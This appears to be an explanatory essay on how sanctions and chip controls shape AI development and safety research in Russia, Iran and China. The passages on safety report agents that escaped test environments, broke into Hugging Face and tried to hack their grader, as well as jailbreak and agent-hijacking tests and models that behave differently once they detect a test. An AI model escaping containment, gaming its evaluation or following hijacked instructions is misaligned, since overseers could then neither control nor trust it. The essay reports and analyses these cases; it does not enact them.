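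Restrictions make more sense for a few jobs than for whole nationalities. An AI company can limit who sees its training methods, check staff for undisclosed foreign employers and watch for unusual downloads. These measures would have applied to Ding without turning away any students. They can't stop an honest engineer from taking years of experience to Tencent, but an American employer can try to keep that engineer by offering better work and a secure visa.

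## What have sanctions done to AI research in Russia and Iran?

Russia and Iran have lost more kinds of foreign contact than China has. Chinese developers can't buy the best American chips, but they can pay foreign suppliers, sell abroad and publish with American colleagues. Russian researchers have faced sanctions on chips, payments, software and institutions since Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and the United States has banned most trade with Iran since 1995. Both governments also restrict their own scientists, and both countries have been at war, so it is hard to tell how much of the damage to AI research comes from sanctions.

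### Russia's chip supply

In 2022 the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan stopped selling advanced chips to Russia. By 2024 Russia's imports of the chips needed for AI had fallen 84 percent from their prewar level, according to a Wall Street Journal analysis of UN trade data that To Vima reprinted. The share from China and Hong Kong rose from 22 percent in 2021 to 92 percent.

Recorded Chinese sales to Russia fell by about a third between 2021 and 2024, but China's share of Russian imports rose because sales from everywhere else almost disappeared. For every 100 units Russia imported in 2021, it imported only 16 in 2024. China and Hong Kong supplied 22 of the 100 and about 15 of the 16. Trade statistics miss most smuggling, so the true decline is probably smaller.

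According to *Tech Sanctions Against Russia* (2023) from DGAP, a German foreign policy institute, Chinese companies avoid deals that could bring secondary sanctions because they depend on Western technology. Secondary sanctions punish firms in other countries for trading with a sanctioned one. In May 2026 German Gref, the head of Sber, Russia's largest bank and leading AI developer, went to China to ask for its most advanced chips. A person with knowledge of the talks told Reuters that they were inconclusive, according to AsiaOne's *Kazakhstan boosts AI co-operation with Russia* (2026). Huawei also has few chips to spare because it can't meet demand in China.

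Chinese companies knew that controls were coming and stockpiled chips, but Russian companies didn't, according to The Bell's *How Russia is losing the AI race*, and later had to pay extra for GPUs that already cost $30,000 to $40,000 each. They now rely on parallel imports, goods that Russian law lets traders bring in without the maker's consent. CNews' *Российский бизнес ищет новые каналы поставок GPU-серверов* (2026) reports that the number of GPU servers arriving this way, previously in the thousands, has dropped sharply.

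Reuters reports that the supercomputers Russia uses to train AI date from before the war, though Moscow State University unveiled one in 2023. The best known, the internet company Yandex's Chervonenkis, has 1,592 Nvidia A100 chips and ranked 19th in the world in November 2021. Training DeepSeek's V3 model took 2.79 million chip-hours on H800s, which are about three times as fast as A100s, so the same run on Chervonenkis would take a little over seven months. Russian companies keep details of their data centers confidential, and some may have far more chips than outsiders know about.

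Russian demand for AI is growing quickly despite sanctions. According to bne IntelliNews' *Russia is not even a contender in the global AI race*, cloud GPU use grew 507 percent in the year to mid-2026. But the most widely used GPU among the companies surveyed was Nvidia's A4000, a 2021 workstation card that can run small models but is of little use for training large ones.

Russia can't replace these chips itself. Its manufacturers hope that by 2030 they can make 28-nanometer chips, which TSMC was already making in 2011. In October 2026 a government working group proposed allowing foreign AI chips in state systems and critical infrastructure because there were no Russian ones, according to CNews.

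The war itself has also done damage. After Ukrainian drones targeted Russian data centers and supercomputers in 2026, President Vladimir Putin signed a decree that lets companies use data centers abroad if the security services agree. Kazakhstan is an obvious choice. Freedom Holding, a large Kazakh bank, plans to buy up to 300 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips, or up to 2,400 chips if each server holds the usual eight. There is no evidence that the bank will rent them to Russians. The American rule of November 2026 also limits remote access for companies from any country under a US arms embargo, including Russia and Iran.

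Some uses of AI need few chips. Sokolov's *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI* describes how Russia has used smuggled components to put AI into weapons on an industrial scale, although its own AI development lags years behind the West.

### Departures, lost partners and new secrecy

Russian officials have said that at least 100,000 IT specialists left in 2022 and did not come back. The Labor Ministry expects a shortage of more than 400,000 by 2030. Anna Fedosova, who worked in the Russian tech industry and now runs a startup in Prague, estimated that 70 to 80 percent of the most talented AI workers have left. Her estimate is one emigrant's impression, but if even half that share has left, the history of German universities suggests that the loss will outlast the sanctions.

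Most of these people left because of the war or the threat of conscription or repression, so sanctions don't account for all of the departures. Sanctions did give some of them another reason to go, since a Russian company can no longer serve Western customers. Arkady Volozh, a founder of Yandex, now runs Nebius, a Dutch company with a multibillion-dollar contract to supply Microsoft with AI computing power. Kiselev (2026) argues in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race* that no Russia-based company could have won that contract even without sanctions, because no global corporation wants Russian state agencies to have access to its data.

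Several Western institutions ended their partnerships with Russia. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) left Skoltech, the Moscow university it had helped found in 2011, the day after the invasion began. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, let its agreement with Russia expire in November 2024, which shut out several hundred scientists from Russian institutions. It kept working with the international nuclear institute at Dubna, near Moscow. Sberbank has been under full US blocking sanctions since April 2022, so the corrected NeurIPS rule still appears to exclude its researchers' papers, though it does not exclude Huawei's.

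A year into the war, a Russian science insider wrote in The Moscow Times that visa problems and institutional bans had made it impossible to attend conferences, and that contact with Western colleagues continued only between individuals. Deliveries of laboratory chemicals had become slower and more expensive. Researchers could still publish, but many faced hostile editors and reviewers.

The number of Russian papers is a poor measure of the damage. In 2022 Clarivate, which owns the Web of Science database, stopped serving Russia, and Moscow suspended the rules that pushed scientists to publish in journals the database covers. The number of Russian papers in international journals would probably have fallen even if Russian research had not changed.

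The Russian state has also made foreign contact dangerous. In 2022 and 2023 the security services arrested three hypersonic flight specialists from one Novosibirsk institute on treason charges, and in 2024 courts sentenced two of them to 14 and 15 years in prison. Their colleagues wrote in an open letter that the institute had checked the men's papers and talks for secrets beforehand. Soviet scientists needed similar clearance, but it usually protected them.

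### Russian models

Russian developers either train a model from scratch or adapt a foreign one, as *T-pro 2.0* (2025) explains. The main examples are:

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| GigaChat 3 Ultra | Sber | 702 billion | From scratch, on a design inspired by DeepSeek V3 |
| GigaChat 3.5 Ultra | Sber | 432 billion | Sber's own hybrid design |
| Alice AI Foundation LLM | Yandex | 80 billion | From scratch |
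| T-pro 2.0 | T-Tech | 32 billion | Alibaba's Qwen 3 |
| RuadaptQwen2.5 | Moscow State University | 32 billion | Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 |

bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026) claims that almost all major Russian AIs are based on foreign models. Sber and Yandex deny this for their largest ones. Darth Sahara (2026), in *Яндекс открыл 80-миллиардную языковую модель, обученную с нуля*, reports that Yandex trained its model on its own data without starting from anyone else's weights. Sber has published checkpoints of GigaChat 3.5, snapshots saved during training, which make it easier for outsiders to check where a model came from.

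Sber trained GigaChat 3 from scratch, but *GigaChat 3 Ultra Preview*, the company's description of the model, credits DeepSeek V3 as the inspiration for its design. Like V3, GigaChat 3 is a mixture of experts, and it uses only about 36 billion of its 702 billion parameters at a time. Sber could build it this way because DeepSeek had published the design.

Sber's own tests suggest that its GigaChat model is about level with older Chinese models. Hugging Face's *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra* reports that the model averaged 60.1 across 15 tests, compared with 61.0 for DeepSeek V3.2. GigaChat did better on some Russian-language tests, but scored 13 to DeepSeek's 29 on Terminal-Bench 2, which requires a model to carry out tasks on a computer's command line.

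Sber released the open-weight GigaChat 4 in November 2026. According to ITWeb's *GigaChat 4, Kandinsky 6.5 and other AI initiatives* (2026), a press release, it can work on its own for several hours and is in the leading group in a comparison with four Chinese models and one French one, but no American models. One of the Chinese models was DeepSeek's V4 Pro, which CAISI found about level with OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025. If GigaChat 4 matches V4 Pro, it is about 15 months behind the American frontier, twice the average Chinese lag. The real lag is probably longer, because companies tend to report better scores than independent testers find.

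Experts told the business daily *Vedomosti* (2026) that Sber's largest model, presumably GigaChat 4, cost 4 billion to 6 billion rubles (roughly $50 million to $70 million) to develop. Leading systems cost hundreds of millions of dollars. In September, Gref and Alexander Krainov, Yandex's director of AI development, publicly acknowledged that Russia trails the United States and China, according to the Russian radio station Business FM (2026).

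### Building on Chinese models

Adapting a foreign model takes a small fraction of the compute needed to train one from scratch. T-Tech, a sister company of the Russian bank T-Bank, gave Qwen 3 additional training that included 40 billion tokens of instructions, according to the model card *T-pro-it-2.0*. DeepSeek trained V3 on about 370 times as many tokens.

Adapting a model to Russian can involve real engineering. A model designed mostly for English and Chinese splits Russian words into many small tokens, which makes every answer in Russian slower and more expensive. Ruadapt, a project that has a model under a Moscow State University account, changes how the model splits text.

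Many Russian companies use Chinese models as they are. The Moscow Times' *Russian Businesses Turn to Chinese AI Models as Demand Surges* (2026) reports that customers of the cloud provider MTS Web Services used 400 billion tokens from Chinese models in the first half of 2026, 11 times as many as in all of 2025. On Yandex's platform, Qwen and DeepSeek together accounted for 35 percent of use, and OpenAI's open-weight models for 7.5 percent.

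Russian companies that want the best closed models buy access through intermediaries, because Russian bank cards no longer work abroad and the main American developers don't offer their services in Russia. CNews' *Российский бизнес тратит 100-150 миллионов в месяц на «серый» доступ* (2026) reports that this resale market barely existed at the end of 2025 and that companies now spend 100 million to 150 million a month on it, which would be less than $2 million if the figure is in rubles.

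Russian developers can keep using a Chinese open-weight model once they have downloaded it, so relying on these models is safer than relying on a foreign online service. But those who build on Qwen can improve only as fast as Alibaba publishes new models. If Beijing or the Chinese companies decided to keep their best models private, these developers would be stuck with aging ones, while Sber and Yandex could at least keep developing their own.

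Moscow's first plan for "sovereign" AI would have made this worse. A draft law in spring 2026 required developers to train models on Russian data. The state oil company Rosneft objected that building AI in isolation was technically unworkable, according to UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet. Meduza (2026) reports that the government had dropped the requirement by June, though approved models must still process user data in Russia and respect its "moral and spiritual values." The law took effect on September 1, and stricter rules on which models qualify follow in March 2027, according to the Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad. Here’s what it’s really selling*.

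### Was Russia behind already?

Russia was a minor power in AI long before 2022. Its researchers published fewer than 50 peer-reviewed AI papers in 2019, while Americans published more than 2,000 and Chinese researchers more than 1,500, according to Stanford University figures cited by Fortune (2022). Kiselev points out that Russian research spending has barely changed as a share of the economy since 2010, either before or after the broad sanctions.

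Kiselev mainly blames weak property rights and a lack of independent courts and political competition. At a 2016 forum in St. Petersburg, the historian Loren Graham told Russian officials and executives who hoped for a technology boom, "You want the milk without the cow." These weak institutions explain why Russian inventions so often fail as products. But they can't be the main reason for the lag in AI models, because China also lacks independent courts and political competition, and its models trail American ones by only months.

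France is a better comparison. It has strong mathematicians, no sanctions and free access to Nvidia chips, yet its leading developer, Mistral, has not caught up with the American companies either. Without sanctions, Russia might have done about as well as France, but it would still be well behind. The sanctions probably account for much of the chip shortage but only part of the total lag. We can't be more precise, because the chip embargo, the departures and the loss of investors all came in 2022, the year ChatGPT was released. Russian AI companies raised about $30 million in venture capital in 2024, while OpenAI alone raised more than $6 billion. But investors would have avoided a country at war even if the law had allowed them to invest.

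### Iran's longer isolation

Iran has been under heavy sanctions for much longer than Russia, with some relief between 2016 and 2018 under the nuclear agreement. Its scientific output still grew from fewer than 1,000 papers a year in the mid-1990s to more than 50,000 by the late 2010s. Iranian universities expanded over the same period and rewarded researchers for publishing, which increased the number of papers but not necessarily their quality. In 2016, two publishers retracted 58 papers by Iranian authors at once for faked peer review and other misconduct. Output might have grown faster or been better without sanctions, but there is no similar unsanctioned country to compare with Iran.

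Sanctions have done more obvious harm to Iranian programmers. In 2019 GitHub, the American site where most of the world's developers share code, restricted accounts in Iran to comply with US law. It restored full service in 2021, after the US Treasury gave it a license. The big American cloud companies don't serve Iranian customers, and Iranian bank cards don't work abroad, so a student in Tehran can't rent a GPU the way a student in Istanbul can. The US government widened its exemptions for internet services in 2022, but many companies still have little reason to serve Iran, a small market where a legal mistake could be very expensive.

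Preprints, code and open-weight models remain free to download, but the Iranian state has repeatedly cut off access to them. It shut down nearly the whole internet for about a week during protests in November 2019, again during the war with Israel in June 2025, and for weeks from January 2026. These shutdowns cut researchers off from ideas that sanctions, which mostly block equipment and payments, would leave within reach.

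War has added to the harm. Israel killed more than ten Iranian nuclear scientists in June 2025, and in November 2026 President Trump threatened to resume bombing Iran after the New Year.

Talented Iranians were leaving well before the latest sanctions. Maryam Mirzakhani studied at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran, took her doctorate at Harvard and in 2014 became the first woman to win the Fields Medal in mathematics. The United States barred most Iranians from entering in 2017 and again in 2025. These bans may have kept some researchers at home but also cut them off from training like Mirzakhani's. CERN has shut out most Russian institutions but still admits Iranian scientists under a special arrangement.

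Sanctions also protected Iranian technology companies for a time, much as Jensen Huang says they protect Huawei. In the 2010s, local versions of Amazon and Uber flourished because the originals couldn't enter the market. According to Kiselev, members of the elite then seized the businesses, and many entrepreneurs gave up. Kiselev gives no figures, but the episode suggests that a protected market helps only if founders can keep their companies.

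In March 2025 the Iranian government presented the prototype of a national AI platform that researchers at Sharif University had built on open-source software. The platform was meant to keep working when the country was cut off from the global internet. Iranian teams have mostly adapted American open-weight models to Persian. For PersianMind, a 2024 model, a University of Tehran team started with Meta's Llama 2 and added 10,000 Persian tokens to its vocabulary. No Iranian model ranks among the world's leading ones.

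China's position is different mainly because of its size. It had about 2.8 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2026, while Yandex's Chervonenkis supercomputer is equivalent to roughly 500. More than 700 million Chinese people use generative AI, while Russia's market for AI software was worth about $318 million in 2025. Chinese companies train models close to the frontier, and other countries build on them. Sber and Yandex can still train their own large models, though more than a year behind the frontier, but most other Russian developers and nearly all Iranian ones adapt models published by American and Chinese companies.

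## Does isolation make AI safety research worse?

Most Russian and Iranian developers build on models that American and Chinese companies have released, so they depend on those companies' safety work. If isolation makes that work worse, the harm reaches every country that uses the models. But some supporters of chip controls argue that the controls make AI safer, because a developer with a comfortable lead can slow down without falling behind.

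### What safety researchers could lose

Safety researchers need strong models to study. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, compares early work on the risks of AI agents to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, because the models of 2023 could not act coherently on their own or deceive people to any significant degree. Chinese researchers have little legal access to the strongest American models. Chhabra (2025), an Anthropic executive, told a Senate committee that the company bars users in China and, since September 2025, companies anywhere that are majority-owned by Chinese firms.

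Chinese researchers can still study Chinese open-weight models, which trail the best American ones by about seven months. They can also examine the inner workings of these models, which few people outside Anthropic can do with Claude. Isolation therefore mostly delays their safety research, but they will be late to notice any problem that first appears in the strongest models.

Isolation could also keep researchers from hearing about accidents. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Nobody had asked them to, and they also tried to hack the system that was grading them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an investigation that engineers in Beijing could read too. But companies don't write up every incident, and engineers hear about the others mainly by talking to staff at those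 companies. Engineers who miss those conversations are like the Chernobyl operators, who never learned what had really happened in the accident at the Leningrad plant.

Outside critics can improve safety work too. In response to reviewers at *Nature*, DeepSeek added details about the model's safety to its R1 paper. The published paper rates the model's built-in safety as moderate, about level with OpenAI's GPT-4o from May 2024, and says the filters on DeepSeek's own service make it safer. A company that stops publishing abroad loses this kind of review.

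Finally, a developer that is behind may shorten its safety tests to catch up. A chip shortage adds to the temptation, because the tests use compute that the developer could otherwise use for customers or experiments. But some Chinese companies have recently become more careful. *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing organization that promotes AI safety, reported in autumn 2026 that Z.ai was releasing GLM-5.3 in stages and that Moonshot had limited how much its Kimi model helps with cyberattacks.

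### Safety work in China

In February 2025 China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of existing institutions. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the association describes itself as the counterpart of the AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States. Other bodies do much of the practical work. TC260, the committee that drafts China's cybersecurity standards, set up an AI safety working group led by the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. AI Safety in China also reports that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a major state-backed testing institution, has widened its safety benchmark to cover frontier risks. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes how companies can register to have CAICT assess their models.

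Chinese officials now take the most extreme AI risks more seriously. In late 2025, AI Safety in China reported that a state-affiliated think tank had ranked loss of control over AI as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. By September 2026, China's AI regulator was warning about loss of control and about AI's use in biology, and TC260 had issued the third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework. The framework is not binding, and Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* explains that the regulator uses yearly updates to keep its influence without passing new binding rules. A speaker on ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said that Beijing has raised the subject but has not decided what it thinks.

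The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security," and the state uses it for censorship as well as for preventing accidents. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns that the Communist Party's political goals limit what Chinese companies and scientists can do, and that parts of the official idea of safety would count as unsafe in freer societies. According to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, people in the industry still think mostly about chip restrictions, government registration of their models, and content rules.

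Chinese developers have made promises similar to those of Western ones. In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, signed voluntary commitments to test their models and manage serious risks. Scott Singer, a Carnegie researcher quoted by China Media Project, sees "a surprising consensus" on safeguards among leading developers in both countries. Tsinghua CISS, a security institute at Tsinghua University, says DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, and Z.ai's co-founder Tang Jie have recently spoken in public about safety evaluation and responsible deployment. Tests of the models are better evidence than promises and speeches, which are easy to make.

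The most detailed Chinese framework, published by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI in July 2025, sorts models into green, yellow and red zones for each type of risk, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and deception. In the first round of tests, no model from any country reached a red zone. A year later, Concordia AI reported that its own risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. In May, it had found that safeguards against misuse were improving, but safety against loss of control was not.

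Chinese researchers were regularly publishing safety papers before the recent surge in official interest. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), an earlier Concordia AI report, counted nearly 15 technical papers a month on frontier AI safety over six months. Eleven research groups wrote a large share of them. The papers covered topics such as making models forget dangerous knowledge, misuse in biology and chemistry, and testing whether models seek power. Western safety researchers also focus on these topics, so Chinese researchers have evidently kept up with the published work.

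There is no direct evidence on joint authorship of safety papers, because the studies of American-Chinese collaboration cover AI or science as a whole. But personal contact continues. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, has a writer who works at Concordia AI, and Bengio spoke at a safety forum in Shanghai in July 2026.

### Testing Chinese models

Tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) suggest that many Chinese models have weak safeguards. In 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4, on 19 benchmarks. Some of the tests used jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, the DeepSeek models gave detailed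 help with phishing, malware and other restricted uses in 95 to 100 percent of tests with public jailbreaks, compared with 5 to 12 percent for the American models.

CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as an email. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow the malicious instructions than agents based on leading American models.

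CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also writes the export controls, and its comparison was somewhat unfair to DeepSeek. It ran DeepSeek's downloaded weights on its own machines, without the filters that DeepSeek says make its service safer, while GPT-5 and Opus 4 are available only as complete services. Still, anyone who downloads DeepSeek's weights also gets them without the filters, and gpt-oss, one of the American models in the test, has open weights too.

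Other testers have reached similar conclusions. The think tank that ranked loss of control as a low priority also found that most of the coding models it tested lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks. In 2026 the independent group Neo Research used a three-year-old jailbreak called "Do Anything Now" to bypass the safety training of DeepSeek's V4 Pro, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Max and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 resisted the same prompt. Neo Research also found that Chinese models can detect tests and behave differently during them, so good results may overstate their safety. American models also behave differently when they detect a test.

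CAISI got mixed results when it tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in 2026. The model helped develop software exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did, but it seemed better at resisting hijacking and jailbreaks than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had tested.

Qwen and Kimi resisted a jailbreak that worked on DeepSeek, even though all three developers face the same chip controls, so isolation can't easily explain the difference. The developers' priorities probably matter more. In another CAISI test, Kimi K2 Thinking censored its answers heavily in Chinese but relatively little in English, Spanish and Arabic. Chinese developers can restrict a model strictly when their government demands it, so weak limits on malware suggest weak incentives more than a lack of skill.

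We can't test directly whether the controls made Chinese models less safe. The controls began in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT was released, so there are almost no earlier Chinese chatbots to compare with later ones. There is also no good comparison group, because the companies that have come closest to the American frontier are nearly all Chinese.

Open weights make weak safeguards more dangerous, because users can remove a model's safety training. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* quotes a warning that open models' growing skill at cyberattacks creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse." Chip controls may have contributed to this risk indirectly, because a company with too few chips to serve many customers has more reason to release the weights so that customers can run the model themselves.

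### Using a lead to slow down

Amodei makes the strongest case that export controls help safety. He argues that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now helps build its successors. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities would greatly reduce the danger, if developers used the time to learn how to align models (make them reliably do what people intend). He proposes that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, and that democratic countries agree on limits to the pace of AI and then try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he wants Washington to seek cooperation with China on AI safety while "holding the line on export controls."

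The controls matter to this plan because the United States may have to slow down before China agrees to do the same, and few American politicians would accept a pause that gave China the lead.

Anthropic has started to slow down on its own. According to Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and it has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Six weeks is about a fifth of the United States' average seven-month lead over China. Amodei wants a slowdown of a year or two, which is roughly two to three times the whole lead, so the United States would fall behind if it slowed down for that long alone.

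A lead in compute may be more useful than a lead in months. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage in compute at nine to one and estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese rival. This would make the American lab only about 1.9 times as fast, because research doesn't speed up in proportion to compute. But the American lab could match its rival's pace with less than a third of its own compute and use the rest for safety and security. Parrack also warns that theft or distillation could erase an American lead overnight, and thinks a slower pace would give labs time to improve their security.

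*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that a slowdown in the United States could also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distill and less advanced methods to steal. That is plausible as long as Chinese progress depends partly on copying, though the best open-weight models are already Chinese.

Critics object to the plan for different reasons. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, so an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the AI industry police itself and notes that Anthropic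 is currently winning the race it wants to slow.

Chinese commentators object that Amodei's AI slowdown plan asks for cooperation and containment at the same time. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the telecom analyst Xiang Ligang called the plan hostile, and that Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Salib, an American, also thinks China won't sign an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place (*How to Make an AI Deal With China*, 2026). Salib would use the threat of trade restrictions to get both countries to agree.

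Another problem is that each American company decides for itself whether to slow down. Anthropic's closest rival is OpenAI, so a seven-month lead over Moonshot doesn't protect Anthropic if it pauses and OpenAI doesn't. The United States can use its lead over China to slow down only if American companies do so together, which is why Amodei's second step asks for government help with coordination.

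### What a racing model adds

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016), the best-known formal model of an AI race, supports the idea that a larger lead is safer. It models several teams competing to build a powerful AI first. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI will not cause a disaster if it wins. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures how hostile the teams are. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

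Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. That would be worth about s − Δ to it, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The second team will therefore not gamble as long as s − Δ is no more than s(1 − e), which simplifies to:

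s ≤ Δ / e

The leader chooses the highest safety level that satisfies this condition. The chance of disaster is then 1 − Δ/e, where Δ is the lead and e is the hostility, or zero if the lead is larger than the hostility. With hostility of 0.8 and a lead of 0.2, the chance is 75 percent. Doubling the lead or halving the hostility cuts it to 50 percent. The units are arbitrary, so these are not forecasts, but the formula shows that the dispute over chip controls depends on how much the controls increase the lead relative to the hostility. If they double both the American lead and the hostility between the two countries, the chance of disaster stays the same.

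The model also gives a surprising result about information. The table shows the average chance of disaster in a race between two teams whose capabilities are drawn at random, worked out from the model's formulas:

| What each team knows | e = 1, capabilities from 0 to 2 | e = 0.5, capabilities from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 56% |
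| Both capabilities | 42% | 42% |

In both examples, teams that know neither their own position nor their rival's take full precautions. A team that knows it is slightly behind realizes it might win by taking fewer precautions, so this knowledge makes the race more dangerous. Learning the rival's position as well raises the risk in the first example but lowers it in the second.

The model implies that isolation could make a race safer by hiding each side's progress, but it assumes that the teams' beliefs are accurate on average. Frightened governments often guess wrong. The United States began its atomic bomb project partly for fear of a German bomb, and the German program turned out to be far behind. An isolated country may also overestimate its rivals and cut its precautions unnecessarily.

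The model's biggest weakness for this question is its assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. Chinese companies reach each American capability some months later and often publish the weights. A lead may make the leader more careful, but it does nothing to make the follower's models safe, so even people who accept Amodei's argument have a reason to want good safety research in China.

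### What rivals can share

Safety research can also help a rival build better AI, since a method that makes a model follow instructions reliably also makes it more useful. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall et al., 2025) examines how much joint work would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner opportunities to do harm. It finds that research on shared protocols and on ways to verify that the other side is keeping an agreement may be suitable for joint work.

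Countries can share protocols for reporting accidents or running tests while revealing little about how to build a model, much as American officials could explain the principle of coded locks for nuclear weapons without revealing a warhead design. Joint testing for dangerous abilities is harder, because a good test of whether a model can help make a pathogen also shows a developer what to train for.

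Chip controls make it harder for governments to verify a joint AI slowdown by counting AI chips and monitoring their use. About half of the compute available to Chinese developers at the start of 2026 came from chips that were smuggled or rented abroad, and owners of smuggled chips have a strong reason to hide them. However, the November 2026 rule makes data center operators disclose more about their Chinese customers, which could help future inspectors.

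Western and Chinese scientists have kept discussing AI safety even when their governments were not. Leading researchers, including Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, have met repeatedly through the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in Britain in October 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, they proposed red lines that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval, or helping to make weapons of mass destruction. In Shanghai in July 2025, they asked developers to show that their systems are safe before deploying them. These statements show that Western and Chinese experts worry about similar things, but most of the signatories don't control the companies that build the models.

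Official talks have moved more slowly. China and the United States both signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in November 2023, and their officials met in Geneva in May 2024. According to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, that meeting made no meaningful progress, and Foreign Ministry officials rather than technical experts led the Chinese delegation. Critics argue that Beijing uses such talks as a cover for complaints about export controls. In late 2025, Xi Jinping told Donald Trump that the two countries had good prospects for cooperating on AI, but according to AI Safety in China, the American side did not acknowledge discussing it.

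The two governments agreed to hold new talks at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. AI Safety in China describes one Chinese analysis that cites the *International AI Safety Report* and Anthropic's Mythos model to argue that losing control of AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises, and that only China and the United States can lead the world to a solution. According to Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026), Xi said in Shanghai in July that AI should be "a symphony of international cooperation" and promised to work with Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia through a new Chinese-backed organization.

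During Xi's visit to Washington in September, China and the US agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The next round was due in November. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reports that Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said AI must develop under human control. Amodei wants strict chip controls but welcomed the incident channel.

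Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to set minimum guardrails for AI safety and discussed superintelligence, but not how to define it. BigGo Finance is an aggregator, so this is weaker evidence than an official text. The American rule against renting chips to Chinese companies took effect the same day, and Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved. The incident channel probably has the best chance of surviving those disputes, because it doesn't require either country to reveal how its models work.
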